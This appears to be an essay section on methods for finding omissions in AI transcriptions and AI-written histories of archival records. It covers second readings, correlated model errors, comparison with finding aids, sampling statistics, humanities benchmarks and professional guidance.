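A checker can find an omission only by comparing the account with something else, such as the original page, a second reading of that page or a catalogue of the collection. Specialists can also compare it with what they already know. Waddington caught ChatGPT's contradictions about Goebbels's diary this way, though she points out that such failures are "visible only to the people who least need the tool". Other readers need a method that relies less on prior knowledge.

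### Reading every page twice

The team working on Havana's prison registers designed its procedure expecting the model to make mistakes, an approach Sanjurjo calls "verification by design". The team gets two readings of each page, each produced without access to the other, so a difference between them points to a possible error. It also records confidence for each field instead of for the whole entry. A single score would hide cases where a prisoner's name is clear but the note about his fate has faded.

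The database also has separate fields for what was read on the page and what was inferred from context, along with the evidence for each inference. For example, a prisoner's age is written on the page, but his motive has to be inferred. Each value is stored with the name and version of the model that produced it, the date, and whether a person has verified it. The record keeps the earlier version of any corrected value, so later researchers can question the change. People make any decision that would alter the meaning of an entry, in discussion with the colleagues in Havana who know the registers best.

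If the database has a field for each prisoner's fate, a dropped death note will leave that field blank, and the team can list every prisoner with a blank. Confidence scores alone can't reveal the omission, because a missing line has no score. A dropped margin note about a second offence is harder to catch by looking for blanks, since most prisoners have no such note and nobody would expect one.

None of this helps if both readings miss the line or the clerk never wrote it. Other sources are unlikely to supply the missing information. According to the Endangered Archives Programme's *Havana's Royal Prison Logbooks (1836-98)*, no other known Caribbean penal records from that period show who was in prison in such detail.

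### When two models miss the same line

Humphries, in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (2026), measured how many errors can be found by comparing models. Gemini 3 Pro's transcription of about 10,000 words of English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had 139 errors, not counting capitals and punctuation. Humphries marked the 374 places where either Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.7 had read something different. Those places included 106 of the errors, or 76%, so a person had to check only about 4% of the text to find them.

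All three models made the other 33 errors in the same way. About a third were corrections of old spellings, such as "Moose" for "Mooss", and five were deletions. Humphries considers the remaining errors insignificant, which is fair for this text. But comparing the models can't reveal a deletion that all of them make, however important it is.

A second reading helps less when both readers tend to miss the same things. Suppose a register records 1,000 deaths and each of two readings misses 100 of them. If the misses are independent, both readings will miss about 10 of the same deaths. If the misses have a correlation of 0.77, both will miss about 79. But the correlated readings would disagree about only 42 deaths, compared with about 180 for the independent ones, so judging the readings by how often they agree would favor the pair that together misses more deaths.

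That correlation comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting is very different from reading old handwriting, so the figure there could be higher or lower. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same developer or shared a basic design. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers may miss a larger share of those mistakes.

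Asking one model to read the same page several times helps even less. *Learnings from Building a Machine That Reads Luhmann's Handwriting Good Enough* describes an attempt to transcribe the index cards of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. On 100 cards, a single reading got 16.3% of characters wrong. A vote among three readings got 17.0% wrong, probably because the model tended to misread a word the same way each time.

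### Comparing the account with a list

A historian can check whether a whole volume is missing by comparing the sources behind an account with evidence of what should exist, such as a finding aid or the numbers on the records. Comparing two readings of the same page can't reveal that kind of gap.

Suppose a court's registers are numbered 1 to 40. The archive has scanned 36 of them, the model received 34, and the finished history cites 12. The historian can ask the archive about the four unscanned registers and look for the two scanned ones that never reached the model, perhaps because an upload failed. The 22 registers that the model received but the history doesn't cite may have been irrelevant, but if they all come from one district, the history has probably neglected that district.

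A spreadsheet is better than a language model for checking what an AI-written history leaves out, because models are poor at listing what is absent. The historian should also mark gaps in the text given to the model, for example with "registers 17 to 20 not scanned". In AbsenceBench, markers helped models identify deleted lines.

The comparison can only be as complete as the list. It would not have revealed the enslaved people in the Dutch East India Company wills, because the index left them out. It also can't detect a line missing from a page the model received.

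Archivists can make these comparisons much easier. *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists* (Colavizza and Jaillant, 2026), written for the Archives & Records Association of the UK and Ireland, advises archives to state whether a digital collection is complete, partial or a sample. The archive should explain whether missing material was lost, legally restricted, not selected or not scanned, and put the explanation where AI tools can also read it. Without this explanation, a model whose search finds nothing has little basis for deciding whether that is evidence of absence or only a gap in the collection.

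Colavizza and Jaillant also recommend measuring how many of the relevant records a chatbot's search finds. To do this, an archivist must first find the relevant records for each test question by other means. They think an archive should document its gaps and prepare its catalogue before it buys another tool.

The historian can then publish a statement of sources with the account, covering what the model searched, what the historian excluded and what was unavailable. For a history based on the Rochambeau papers, the historian might explain that a French commander kept them, that the rebels' own words hardly appear in them, and that nobody searched for other collections. The statement should also list any passages that a safety filter blocked. It can include only the gaps that the historian has noticed.

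### Asking again in a different way

Some omissions come from how the question is worded, so a historian can check for them by asking a different one. A request for an economic history of a colony may produce an account of planters and exports, while a question about who lived in its households brings up servants, children and enslaved people. The historian can also ask in another language or use a model from another developer. Models gave different accounts of Transylvania in Romanian and Hungarian. AI can also provide valuable leads to sources. Waddington says it led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she had not known existed.

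Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps most when it has learned a fact but seldom includes it in its answers. If a fact appears in one answer out of five, it will appear at least once in ten independent answers about 89% of the time. Repeating the question will not recover a fact that no model has learned.

The historian shouldn't settle differences between models by majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority answer was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

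A vote among models would remove from a history the people whom only one model had mentioned. It is better to keep every name that any model produces and look for each in the sources. This takes more work because some names will be invented. For example, the two chatbots that made up a diary for Setsuko S. would have given a historian two false leads.

### What a clean sample proves

A person who reads the original page can find a line that every model missed. Few projects can check every page of a large collection this way, but they can check a random sample.

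Suppose that a historian compares 200 of a register's 10,000 entries with the original pages and finds no omissions. If a share p of all the entries were faulty, the chance of drawing 200 sound ones would be about:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰

The chance of finding no faults in 200 entries falls to 5% when the fault rate, p, is about 1.5%, which statisticians call the 95% upper limit. For a sample of n entries with no faults, the limit is roughly 3/n, and 3/200 is 1.5%. So even if all 200 entries are correct, the register could still contain about 150 faulty ones. To lower that figure to about 15, the historian would have to check about 2,000 entries and find no faults.

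The result is weaker for information that only some entries contain. If a tenth of the prisoners died in custody, a sample of 200 would include only about 20 deaths. Even if the transcription had all 20, it could be missing up to 14% of the deaths in the register. The calculation also assumes that the historian notices every omission in the sample. If the historian is tired and notices only half of them, the upper limit for faulty entries doubles to 3%.

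The historian has to draw the sample from the original pages. An entry the model skipped has no row in the database, so a sample of rows can't include it.

The sample also gives no information about records that never entered the collection. If the prison had held another 2,000 people whom no clerk registered, none of them could have been in the sample, and the historian would still have got the same clean result and the same limit of 1.5%. Evidence about them would have to come from elsewhere, such as a contractor's bill for more meals than the registered prisoners could have eaten.

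Large projects need to check samples of their transcriptions, even when the transcriptions look excellent. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) compared five machine methods with a transcription that people had typed twice, for roughly 290,000 entries about American physicians in 1912 and 1921. The machine and typed versions matched closely, but an entry missing from both would not appear in the comparison. The researchers therefore plan to check a sample against images of the original pages.

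Commercial machine processing cost an estimated €0.03 a page, before engineering and review, compared with €14.70 for manual transcription. If checking a page by hand costs as much as transcribing it, checking one page in every hundred would add only about €0.15 to the average cost of a page, so cost is a weak reason to skip checking entirely.

### Testing a model before using it

A historian can also find out in advance what a model tends to miss. *The RISE Humanities Data Benchmark* (Hindermann, Marti and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of small tests built from real research documents, with answers that people have verified by hand. RISE, a research support unit at the University of Basel, runs the tests, which now number 13 and range from a fifteenth-century manuscript to nurses' duty rosters from 2025. RISE's *Which language model works best with your data?* (2026) gives access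 to every prompt and answer, so a historian can see what a model missed as well as its score.

In RISE's *Medieval Manuscripts* test, the hardest pages were one with three additions and one with a 279-character note in the margin. The Havana model tends to drop marginal notes, so a project whose documents have many of them should include plenty in its own test.

In a test that RISE added in November 2026, models draw a box around each of the 5,494 entries in Basel's 1890 business directory. Anyone who lays the boxes over the scan can easily see which entries don't have one. RISE's *New benchmark* reports that four OpenAI models scored 99.8 or 99.9 out of 100, while 62 of the 115 models scored below 10. Some of the low-scoring models had found the entries but gave their positions on the wrong scale.

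Software can also record a failure as a correct report that there was nothing to find. Until November 2026, RISE's scoring program gave full marks for an unreadable answer about a blank personnel card. RISE corrected this and rescored the affected answers. Gemini 4 Neon's answers on the medieval manuscript were all empty or incomplete because the model had used up its output limit on reasoning. An archive that processed thousands of pages automatically would need to count the answers it received, because it could otherwise treat an empty file as a sign that the page was blank.

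No single model is best at everything. The top seven models in RISE's overall ranking are too close to separate, with averages from 88.4 to 90.3. A higher price doesn't reliably mean better results either. On a set of eighteenth-century German advertisements, GPT-4.1 mini scored 96.8 at a total cost of $0.016, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 at $0.98. A project with similar documents could use the cheaper model and spend the difference on checking.

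These tests measure how well models read documents and extract information, not how well they write history. Scholars also decide what counts as a correct answer, and RISE's *Two New Papers on LLM Benchmarking for Humanities Tasks* describes the answer keys as explicit interpretive choices, not objective truth. If a scholar decides that marginal notes don't belong in a transcription, a model can leave them out and still get full marks.

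### What professional bodies advise

The main American guidance for historians so far is about teaching. The American Historical Association's *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025) warn that AI can make the past seem fully knowable, and urge teachers to have students work with the gaps and silences in the record. Students must never cite an AI-generated reference without checking the original. Checking originals exposes inventions, but two other recommendations are better for finding omissions. Students who use AI to start a bibliography must also search other databases and sources. The association also suggests that students compare an AI summary with the original article and judge whether the summary includes the article's most important contributions.

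The same document says AI cannot surprise historians with unpublished materials, but the discovery of Chabot's diary has since contradicted this. In 2025 the American Historical Association set up a separate committee to propose guidelines or standards for research and publication. The committee has a two-year term, according to the association's *Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence in History Research and Publications*, so its proposals may not arrive until 2027.

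Journals have started to make their own rules about AI. Early American Studies' *EAS AI Policy* (2026) discourages its use and requires authors to disclose which tools and prompts they used, for what purpose and at what stage. Authors remain fully responsible for accuracy, and the journal can withdraw an article if it discovers undisclosed use, even after accepting it. Disclosing a prompt can help readers see why an answer was narrow. But the policy doesn't require authors to list the sources the tool couldn't reach, which would tell readers more about what might be missing.

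American archivists are also still working on their advice. The Society of American Archivists approved a task force in March 2026. According to its *AI Task Force* page, the group has 22 months to develop guidance on best practice, including for cataloguing and helping researchers. TS-EAS's *Transparency in Descriptive Practices* already explains how a finding aid can record an archive's use of AI. A historian who checks an AI-written account for gaps by comparing it with a finding aid needs to know whether AI also wrote the finding aid.

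### Who does the checking?

Models produce text much faster than people can check it. Waddington has built archival databases in days, work that would once have taken her months. If a model drafted 1,000 biographies of Havana's prisoners in an afternoon and a historian needed an hour to compare each one with the registers, checking them all would take about six months of full-time work.

The people who know the records best may have little time to check an AI's work. Yaimara Izaguirre, the Havana project's researcher in Cuba, photographed the registers page by page, and the team relies on colleagues there for difficult readings. Sanjurjo describes days-long power cuts and shortages of food and medicine in Cuba, while British universities are cutting staff and increasing workloads. Sanjurjo also warns that the models' biases on Hispanic colonial records have largely not been measured, so nobody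 can be sure which pages most need a person to check them.

AI can do some of the checking, but people still have to deal with its false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models reviewed AI-generated work for errors. When a model reviewed its own work, 25% of the errors it reported were real, compared with 28% when a different model reviewed it. People also can't safely skip the reports that sound minor. Different-model reviewers labelled 70% of the real errors as major or critical, but also 55% of the false ones.

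Letting a second model make the corrections is risky for the same reason. Humphries found that this used to improve transcriptions, but the latest models tend to introduce as many errors as they fix. Marking the disagreements for a person to review worked much better. To find omissions, the checker also needs the source and a list of specific facts to look for, since AI judges that simply compared medical notes with transcripts did little better than chance.

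Human checkers are an imperfect standard. Ortu and colleagues found only moderate agreement among the people who rated answers in the HistoricalMisinfo test. A project should have two people check some of the same pages to find out how much a single checker misses.

Journals can't count on AI to reduce their reviewers' work. Early American Studies requires reviewers to promise not to put other authors' work into AI tools, which protects unpublished research but means they must check a long manuscript by hand. Few reviewers will have time to compare the manuscript's sources with a finding aid, so the author will usually have to do that and include the results.

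Universities could train more checkers. Sanjurjo recommends giving students a scanned document and its machine transcription, then grading them on the mistakes they find, including omissions. The students would also learn to read old handwriting, which they may not do if they always rely on a model's transcription. Projects that don't yet have enough checkers can still publish unchecked entries, as long as each entry shows whether a person has compared it with the page.
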